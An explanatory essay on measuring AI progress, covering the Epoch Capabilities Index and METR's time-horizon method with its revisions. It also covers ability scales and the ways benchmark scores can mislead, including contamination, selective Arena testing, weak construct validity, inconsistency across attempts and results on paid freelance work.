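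Nobody had run the most typical tests of the fourth ability on models released after mid-2024, so it may reflect which tests were popular in which years rather than a real ability. The researchers therefore left it out of their forecasts.

Epoch AI has taken a simpler approach and publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with an overall score of 160. Estimating these indices takes less data than estimating four abilities at once, but someone has to decide in advance which tests belong together.

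One number is a reasonable summary of a long trend in language models, because successive generations differ much more than developers' specialities do. The number is a poor guide to which of two leading models is better at a particular job. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good at its speciality.

### What a point is worth

Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves". Like Elo ratings, they have no natural zero, so a model with 160 isn't twice as capable as one with 80. Differences do have a technical meaning, because on any given benchmark ten more points multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor wherever it starts, about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Ten-point gains may still not be equally important, and the constant factor depends on the S-shaped curve, which fitted the data no better than straight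 lines did.

The index also does not measure a model's cost or speed. If a company cut a model's price by 90% without changing its answers, the model would be far more useful, but its ECI would stay the same.

The choice of benchmarks affects what the index covers more than how stable it is. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. It had no tests of speech recognition or robotics, so a breakthrough in either would have left the scores unchanged. Dropping benchmarks at random can't reveal this bias, because every random selection comes from the same limited set.

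For the same reason, the method can't simply absorb the older records of chess, speech and image recognition. It needs test takers in common, and a chess program from 1997 can't take a science exam. Using a modern language model, which can do both, as a link wouldn't solve this, because its chess results would only show how its chess compares with the old program's. They wouldn't show what science score the old program's chess rating corresponds to. Joining tests works when they measure much the same ability at different levels of difficulty, so comparing progress between fields that share no ability requires a measure from outside the tests.

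## Human working time and human ability as common yardsticks

People both play chess and transcribe speech, so measuring AI systems against people makes it possible to compare such different fields. The human-normalised scores used for Atari measure systems against people one game at a time. Broader proposals measure tasks by how long they take a person or how much of a human ability they require.

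### The Turing Ratio

In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. The result reveals little about a system much weaker or much stronger than people. *The Turing Ratio* (Masum, Christensen and Oppacher, 2003) proposed comparing how well an algorithm and people perform the same task, on a scale that continues past human level.

Their examples were games and levels of talent worked out from pairwise comparisons. Elo ratings have the property they wanted, because the scale has no upper limit and can cover both people and programs.

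To get from single tasks to overall ability, they suggested weighting each ratio by how common and how important the task is, which they called task breadth. Someone has to choose these weights, and the result depends on them. Suppose, in an invented example, that a program performs at twice the human level in chess and half the human level in translation. With equal weights it averages 1.25, which is better than a person. If translation counts nine times as much as chess, the average is 0.65, which is worse.

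*The Turing Ratio* also recommended following the ratios over time and counting the programmers' time and hardware that went into each result, much as Brundage did twelve years later. There is little sign that anyone applied the proposal. PhilArchive lists one work that cites the paper, an encyclopedia entry on the Turing test, although a philosophy archive would miss most citations in computer science. The researchers who made human time a popular measure in 2025 credited the idea to a 2023 essay by Richard Ngo and to similar concepts in two reports from 2020.

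### How to measure a time horizon

Those researchers work at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do without human help. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, described the method:

1. Collect tasks that a computer can mark automatically.
2. Pay skilled people to do them, and time each attempt. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the length is 60 minutes.
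3. Have each AI agent (a model with software that lets it use tools and work in steps) attempt every task about eight times, and count each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. For each agent, fit a curve of the chance of success against the logarithm of task length.
5. Find the length at which the curve passes 50%. This is the agent's time horizon.

The curve is the logistic function from item response theory:

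$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's time horizon, and the slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to do it instead of on the test takers' results, so its scale is in units of time, which people understand.

Suppose an invented agent, Heron, completes 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. The log-odds of those rates are 1.2 and −1.2. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, so the log-odds fall by 2.4 over four doublings, which makes the slope 0.6. They reach zero, or even odds, halfway, after two doublings. Heron's time horizon is therefore one hour, and the curve gives its chance of success at other lengths:

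| Task length for people | Heron's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

A one-hour horizon for Heron refers to how long tasks take people, not how long Heron works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates. Heron's chance of success can also differ from 50% on individual one-hour tasks. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

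A long task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A better example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault.

### The 2025 results

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, took people between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 took from a minute to 30 hours, and seven were machine learning research projects of eight hours each. The human testers had about five years of relevant experience on average, and spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

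The study covered 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025. GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. On the fitted trend, the time horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. The researchers resampled the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times, which gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time. The most recent models were above the trend, a possible sign of faster growth.

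They were more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a set that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's measured horizon but affects the growth rate much less.

The early part of the trend depends on tasks that take seconds, since models released before 2023 could do little else. When the researchers left those tasks out and looked only at 2023–2025, the trend agreed with the longer one. They also read a sample of failed attempts and found that repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1.

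### The revised tasks and their ceiling

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. It also recalculated the horizons of 14 models:

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | 95% interval, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 |
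| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32–106 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170–729 |

Estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that comparison reuses the old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The measured growth rate therefore depends partly on which tasks are used, even when the same organisation chooses them by much the same principles.

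The bigger problem was a shortage of long tasks. The essay *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that only 14 of the original tasks fell in that range. The revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those and used estimates for the others.

Within weeks, the new task set was also becoming too easy for models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but with a very wide margin of error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR warned against taking the figure literally. Cotra also noted that, of the 19 software engineering tasks rated at more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time.

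The margin of error grows so much because the 50% point moves towards the length of the longest tasks in the data, or past it. With a slope of 0.6, a model that completes 60% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of about 13 hours, while one that completes 70% has a horizon of about 21 hours. In a set with 31 eight-hour tasks, three more successes would make that difference.

Technical choices also matter more for long time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake in the curve fitting cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It gave no horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

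The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026 and gave results from a new set that includes much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

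### Time horizons in other fields

All these horizons are for software and research tasks. In July 2025 METR applied the method to other kinds of work, using published scores instead of running new tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had to find human times for benchmarks whose makers had often never timed anybody:

| Benchmark | Task | Source of human times |
|---|---|---|
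| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Average of two experts' times |
| MATH | Contest problems | One researcher's times on 28 problems |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest problems | Estimates from the exam's three-hour limit |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | The same researcher's typical times on similar problems |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | Engineers' estimates |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | Length of human demonstrations |
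| WebArena | Using websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| RLBench | Simulated robot tasks | Length of demonstrations |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla's driving software | Driving | Distance, at assumed speeds |

Many of these times are rough. The researcher, Thomas Kwa, estimated that easy, medium and hard programming problems take 8, 20 and 40 minutes, based on memories of preparing for job interviews. When a benchmark published only an overall score, METR couldn't estimate the slope, so it assumed the average from its own tasks, about 0.6, and looked for the horizon that would produce the published score.

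Driving needed a different calculation. Tesla owners report how far the software drives, on average, before a person takes over. If failures are equally likely at every moment and come k minutes apart on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This chance falls to 50% when t is 0.69k, so a car that averages 100 minutes between failures has a time horizon of 69 minutes.

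In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's software doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every 3 months for models on the harder mathematics contest. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

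Rough timing cannot fully explain the large differences between fields. Even if the human times were off by a factor of two or three, computer use would still be far behind mathematics. The similar growth rates are less certain, because an assumed slope can distort them. METR could estimate the slope on LiveCodeBench, and the horizon there appeared to grow faster when the assumed slope was used instead.

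The choice of fields also limits the finding. People build benchmarks for tasks whose answers are easy to check, and developers can train models most easily on the same tasks. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks barely test.

### Whose time counts

The time a task takes a person depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software repairs to contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. The AI agents' success rates were in line with what the contractors' times would predict, and lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

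METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. Specifying the person makes the time horizon meaningful, but a company whose experienced staff do the work should expect a much shorter one.

The choice of person may not affect the growth rate. If maintainers were ten times faster at every task, all horizons would fall to a tenth and the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time changes only if the proportional error varies with task length. This may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, where engineers estimated how long each repair would take. They underestimated the easiest repairs by more than the rest, which makes weak models' horizons too short and growth appear too fast. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

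*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, tested how much errors in the human times could affect METR's results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. The post could not test, for lack of data, whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers. If it did, those tasks would look too short, and the growth rate would be wrong as well.

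### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have complete instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But success rates rose at a similar pace on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

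This is good evidence against the claim that AI is improving only on tidy problems. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison doesn't show what happens without automatic scoring. METR has since found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

The November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of those tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a working week on checkable tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would do in a week of choosing research directions.

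In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the horizons implied by METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for its research work and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are approximate because Naam derived the horizons, which METR had not measured, from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Still, a gap of some size fits METR's findings about messy work.

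### Why 50%

METR uses a 50% success rate mainly because it can measure that threshold, though few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task in a hundred would account for all the failures allowed.

In the 2025 study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones and doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. METR expects higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend. More recent figures, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data in October 2026, give some reason for doubt:

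| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but its 80% horizon was only 6% longer. The interval for that 80% horizon runs from 27 to 170 minutes, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, someone who wants to hand over work without checking it would have seen much less progress between the two models than the usual chart shows.

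People aren't fully reliable either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring a model's horizon by the longest tasks on which it is more reliable than METR's testers. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months at a fixed 50% success rate over the same period. But the testers succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR says many attempts failed because the person lacked the right expertise or didn't try hard enough. A model could therefore be more reliable than these testers without being more reliable than a competent, motivated professional.

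### Human difficulty and machine difficulty

The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This holds well on METR's original tasks, where length accounts for 83% of the variation in average success rates. It fails badly for video, where one Gemini model answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is not a useful measure of the model. METR therefore leaves out a benchmark if, for most models, doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

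Price doesn't work as a substitute for time. On SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs, o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

Human time can be a very misleading guide to how hard different kinds of task are for AI. The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI* compares simple computer tasks, which take people about two minutes, with finding information in texts that would take people days to read. In 2025 the best systems completed just over 40% of the computer tasks and were already good at finding the information. A time horizon therefore depends on both the model and the set of tasks, so a horizon measured on software tasks can't represent AI as a whole.

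Even within software, task difficulty doesn't rise evenly with human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced METR's straight line between human time and difficulty with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on held-out tasks. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily.

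Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, at the start of the flat stretch, so a fairly small improvement in ability may have lengthened its successors' horizons a lot. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They recommend publishing the curve relating time to difficulty alongside the horizons, especially as METR adds longer tasks.

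### Scales of human ability

Human working time gives each task a single number, whatever makes the task hard. Ability scales measure each source of difficulty separately, which is the approach Hernández-Orallo favoured when he argued for measuring abilities instead of tasks.

Experts described five levels for each of the OECD's nine AI Capability Indicators, from abilities that AI already had to abilities that fully match people's. They then placed the best existing systems at the level those systems reliably met, using benchmark results where suitable ones existed and their own judgement elsewhere.

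The first ratings describe AI in late 2024. The experts put it at level 3 in language, in creativity, in vision, and in knowledge, learning and memory. They put it at level 2 in social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, manipulating objects and robotic intelligence. It fell short of level 4 in language because it tended to make things up and had weaknesses in analytical reasoning.

These scales cover abilities such as social interaction, for which few good benchmarks exist, so they avoid some of the bias towards work that a computer can mark. But they are too coarse to show a trend from year to year, because a model could improve a great deal and stay at level 2. Nobody has established that level 2 in manipulation is as far from human ability as level 2 in problem solving. The ratings are also two years old and predate most of the gains from reasoning models.

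In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, began by rating benchmark questions. They wrote 18 rubrics for things that can make a question hard, such as reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5, with examples. GPT-4o then applied all 18 to more than 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. A question about an everyday object might get a 0 for scientific knowledge, and one that requires graduate physics a 4 or 5.

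A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly. If a model gets 80% of questions right at level 2 of scientific knowledge, 50% at level 3 and 20% at level 4, its ability is 3. A time horizon also marks the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time, but it measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person instead of by a rubric. Each model gets a profile of 18 numbers, one for each scale, instead of a single number.

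The ratings exposed flaws in the benchmarks. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required specialised knowledge, so a low score could reflect a lack of either. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, had hardly any easy or hard questions. Among the 15 language models in the study, larger ones had more knowledge, while training for reasoning improved abilities such as logic and abstraction. The profiles also helped to predict whether a model would answer a particular new question correctly, and did so better than methods that used only the question's text, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks.

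The ratings are most useful for long records because they don't depend on which models took the test. The Epoch Capabilities Index can place a new benchmark only after models with known abilities have taken it, but a rater can use a rubric to rate the benchmark's questions before any model has tried them. The rater must apply the rubric consistently, and GPT-4o may misjudge how much reasoning a problem needs when the problem is far too hard for it to solve.

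## What benchmark scores leave out

A benchmark records a score, but people usually want to know about an ability, such as understanding speech or doing a job. The score differs from the ability by some error, and the effect on a trend depends on how that error changes:

$$\text{change in score} = \text{change in ability} + \text{change in error}$$

A test that makes every system look 5 points better than it is still shows the right trend, but if it overrates each new system a little more than the last, the trend is too steep.

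### Grace's selection argument

In 2013 Grace gave two reasons to expect measured progress to be faster than progress in general. One is that unusually fast progress attracts attention, so a survey of well-known fields will probably find faster progress than a random sample would. Unusually slow fields can become well known too, but Grace advised readers to treat many of the estimates as optimistic.

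Within a field, researchers work hardest on qualities they can measure, especially when the measure guides their research, and put less effort into vaguer ones. If gains in the measured quality don't fully carry over to the others, scores will rise faster than the ability people care about. For example, it is easier to measure how well speech recognition works in one setting than to measure how many of the settings people care about it can handle.

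Researchers could test the first claim by picking tasks at random, before anyone knows how well AI does on them, and checking whether AI improves on them as fast as on popular benchmarks. They could test the second by scoring the same models for several years with both an automatic test and careful human judgement of whole jobs. If the two scores rose together, the second claim would be wrong for that kind of work, even if researchers had paid attention only to the automatic test.

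*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) came close to running the first test. The study took more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's descriptions of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. It found that AI had improved continuously across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This is evidence against a strong version of Grace's argument, in which AI improves mainly where researchers are looking. But the study covered only text tasks suited to language models, so it left out much of the work where progress may be slower.

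Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) has more evidence that gains spread. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, although developers probably never trained them on it. They also rebuild software nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. It is less clear how far the gains extend to work that is hard to check, where Grace's second claim matters most.

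### Questions that models have already seen

Grace had to consider an early form of contamination. The SAT-solving contests published their problems and reused some of them, so programmers could have tuned their solvers to the old ones. But solvers made similar progress on the randomly generated problems, which were new each time. Grace therefore concluded that tuning probably did not have a big effect, though the two kinds of problem also differ in other ways.

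Comparing scores on public and hidden questions is still a useful check. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) does this for a new benchmark with 25 ranked entries. The entries ranked in almost the same order on the hidden tasks as on the public ones. The rank correlation was 0.87, so about 280 of the 300 possible pairs were in the same order on both. Public and hidden scores differed by 2.7 points on average. This is a good result, but developers had had little time to train on the public tasks. Repeating the comparison a year later would be more informative, because a growing advantage on the public tasks would suggest contamination.

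Training on questions similar to a benchmark's can raise a model's score even if the exact questions aren't in the training data. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models with different amounts of data from Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions of the same kind. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. Some of that gain may be real skill at answering such questions, but a reader could easily mistake it for a broader improvement.

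Contamination tends to distort both the level of scores and the slope of the trend, because later models have had more chance to see a test's questions. Suppose new models' true scores would be 50% in 2024, 55% in 2025 and 60% in 2026, and that leaked questions add nothing in the first year, 4 points in the second and 8 in the third. The measured scores would be 50%, 59% and 68%, so the apparent gain would be 18 points instead of 10. Once every new model has seen most of the questions, the error may stop growing. The slope would then be roughly right again, though the scores would still be too high.

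Nobody has a good estimate of this effect across AI as a whole. Ho and colleagues compared advertised and unadvertised benchmarks, but they included too few to settle the question.

### Selective testing and reporting

Singh and colleagues also examined how companies used Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. Their data covered two million votes and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

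The best score among several versions is partly luck, though choosing the best version is reasonable if they really differ. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 15 points too high. With 27 versions, it will be about 20 points too high. An error this large could easily change the order of closely matched models, such as the top four in March 2026, which were within 22 points of each other. The audit ended almost a year earlier, so it doesn't show whether private testing affected those ratings.

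This kind of luck mainly distorts the level of a company's ratings. If a company tests 27 versions before every release, each rating is inflated by about the same amount, so the trend in its ratings is unaffected. The trend becomes too steep only while the number of versions is growing. The bias matters more for comparisons between companies, because most developers did not have the option of testing many versions.

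The companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models got 29.7% combined. Given the ArenaHard experiment, the extra data could have helped the larger companies train specifically for Arena.

Arena had also stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Voters no longer compare the removed models with new ones, so the removed models' ratings are based on older opponents and older questions. This makes early and late ratings harder to compare, and can make the long-run trend look too steep or too shallow.

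Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this. Their complaint that Arena favoured bigger rivals suits their employer, but the evidence is detailed, and much of it comes from public voting data that others can check.

### Tests that measure something else

A test has *construct validity* if its score is good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. GSM8K, for instance, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It gives models school word problems and scores them on whether their final answers match the official ones. The score can mislead if the problems are a poor sample of mathematical reasoning, or if models lose marks for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

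Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for weaknesses in 445 language model benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them down with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts read those that remained. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used margins of error or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

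These percentages are approximate. When two experts read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review counts design weaknesses but doesn't measure how wrong any particular score is. A benchmark with a contested definition may still correctly rank two models.

Poor validity changes the slope of a benchmark's trend when models improve at different rates on the skill being measured and on irrelevant parts of the test. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of benchmarks required answers in a specific format, which can be hard for models. Suppose one model solves 60% of a set of mathematics problems but writes only 70% of its solutions in the required format, so it scores 42%. Its successor solves 63% and always follows the format, so it scores 63%. The score rises by 21 points, although the share of problems solved rises by only 3. Once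 models always follow the format, the trend accurately reflects progress in mathematics.

Some benchmark flaws mostly affect the level of scores rather than their trend over time. AIME is a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Models do worse with larger numbers, so their AIME scores overstate how well they would do on similar problems that use them. If the difference is the same for every model, the trend in AIME scores is still right.

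*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a way to check what a test measures without inspecting its questions. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. Epoch AI's correlations meet the first condition more clearly than the second, because scores on different kinds of benchmarks correlate almost as strongly as scores on the same kind. A rising score on a mathematics test is therefore good evidence that a model has improved, but weaker evidence that it has improved at mathematics in particular.

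### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks report a model's average accuracy across all questions. This doesn't show whether the model would answer a question correctly a second time, or answer a slightly different version correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built to measure this. The Google researchers started from widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes by leading models.

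They then wrote new questions that were easy for people but that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four similar questions. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

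The five best of the 18 models got 96–98% of answers right on a single attempt and scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. But under the strict rule they passed only 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, with 97.8% on one attempt and 92.4% under the strict rule. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families and the weakest model 18.6%.

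If each answer independently had a 97.8% chance of being right, Astra would have passed about 70% of families (0.978^16). It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few families. Misreading a picture caused 73% of wrong answers across all the models.

The independent case is still useful for seeing how the two measures can move differently:

| Right on one attempt | Right 16 times in a row |
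|---|---|
| 80% | 3% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 95% | 44% |
| 99% | 85% |

Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% almost doubles the chance of getting 16 answers in a row right, but it looks like a small gain on an ordinary chart, and the benchmark would seem nearly saturated. The chart can therefore flatten just as models are becoming reliable enough to use without supervision.

Average accuracy can rise while consistency falls. One model might always get the same 90% of questions right and always fail the rest, while its successor has a 95% chance of getting each question right. Average accuracy would rise by 5 points, but the share of questions answered correctly 16 times in a row would fall from 90% to 44%. Averaging over repeated runs doesn't reveal this inconsistency. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates*, scores from separate runs had a correlation of at least 0.98, yet only 79% of individual results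 were the same in all three runs.

Humanity's First Exam consists of questions that AI had failed, the reverse of the selection that worried Grace. Scores are therefore lower than they would be on a random set of easy questions. The measured rate of progress may be distorted too. Some of the failures that qualified a question were bad luck for the five models used in the selection. Later models didn't go through the same filter, so comparing the two groups would somewhat exaggerate progress. People also get some of these questions wrong. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which doesn't show how often they would get 16 in a row.

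As the benchmark was only released in November 2026, it can't yet show whether consistency is improving faster or slower than average accuracy.

### Scores on paid work

Another way to check benchmark trends is to have AI do jobs that people have paid for. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, worth more than $140,000. People compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of AI results they judge acceptable.

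The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The record then rose to 4.17%, and by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

Part of the increase came from a better set-up. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the newer models worked with a second agent that checked each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. The sixfold rise therefore combines the effects of better models, better software around them and larger budgets, which the scores don't separate.

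In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, a set of professional tasks from OpenAI, along with the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on all three rise. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

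Epoch AI has tried to measure more of what benchmark scores leave out by giving models its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The models have to gather the background information themselves, and Epoch AI judges their work by the standard it expects of employees. In February 2026, an AI system failed every task in a first, informal version. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. The later *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models it tested, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the employee standard.

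Benchmarks and paid work both show that AI is improving quickly, and their rankings of the best models partly match. Fable 5 led both the Remote Labor Index and the September edition of the ECI, but the size of its lead differed. The Pro version of GPT-5.5 was less than a point behind Fable 5 on the ECI, while the standard version, with a third of the budget, completed well under half as many freelance projects as Fable 5.

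Benchmarks differ most in the level of AI performance they show. The best models almost matched the human baseline for software repairs on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, but still failed more than four in five freelance projects in 2026. Hong and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to benchmarks that compare AI with earlier AI, to tasks chosen because they are easy to mark, and to developers who train their models to do well on the tests.

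Which trend is steeper depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or as ratios. The Remote Labor Index rose by 13 percentage points in about nine months, much less than SWE-bench Verified gained against its human baseline in a year. But the index started so low that its score grew far faster as a ratio. The results on paid work therefore support Grace's view that benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is at whole jobs, though they don't clearly show that benchmarks exaggerate the rate of improvement.

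### Remedies and what they cost

Secret questions are the most direct protection against contamination. Humanity's First Exam keeps 432 of its 544 questions private and runs its tests without internet access, according to Rojas's *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026). But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, which were common in the first version of FrontierMath. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts Arena and Scale AI as private evaluators because they hide some or all of their process, so readers have to trust them. Private questions also don't stay fully secret, since a tester usually has to send them to the developer's servers to get answers.

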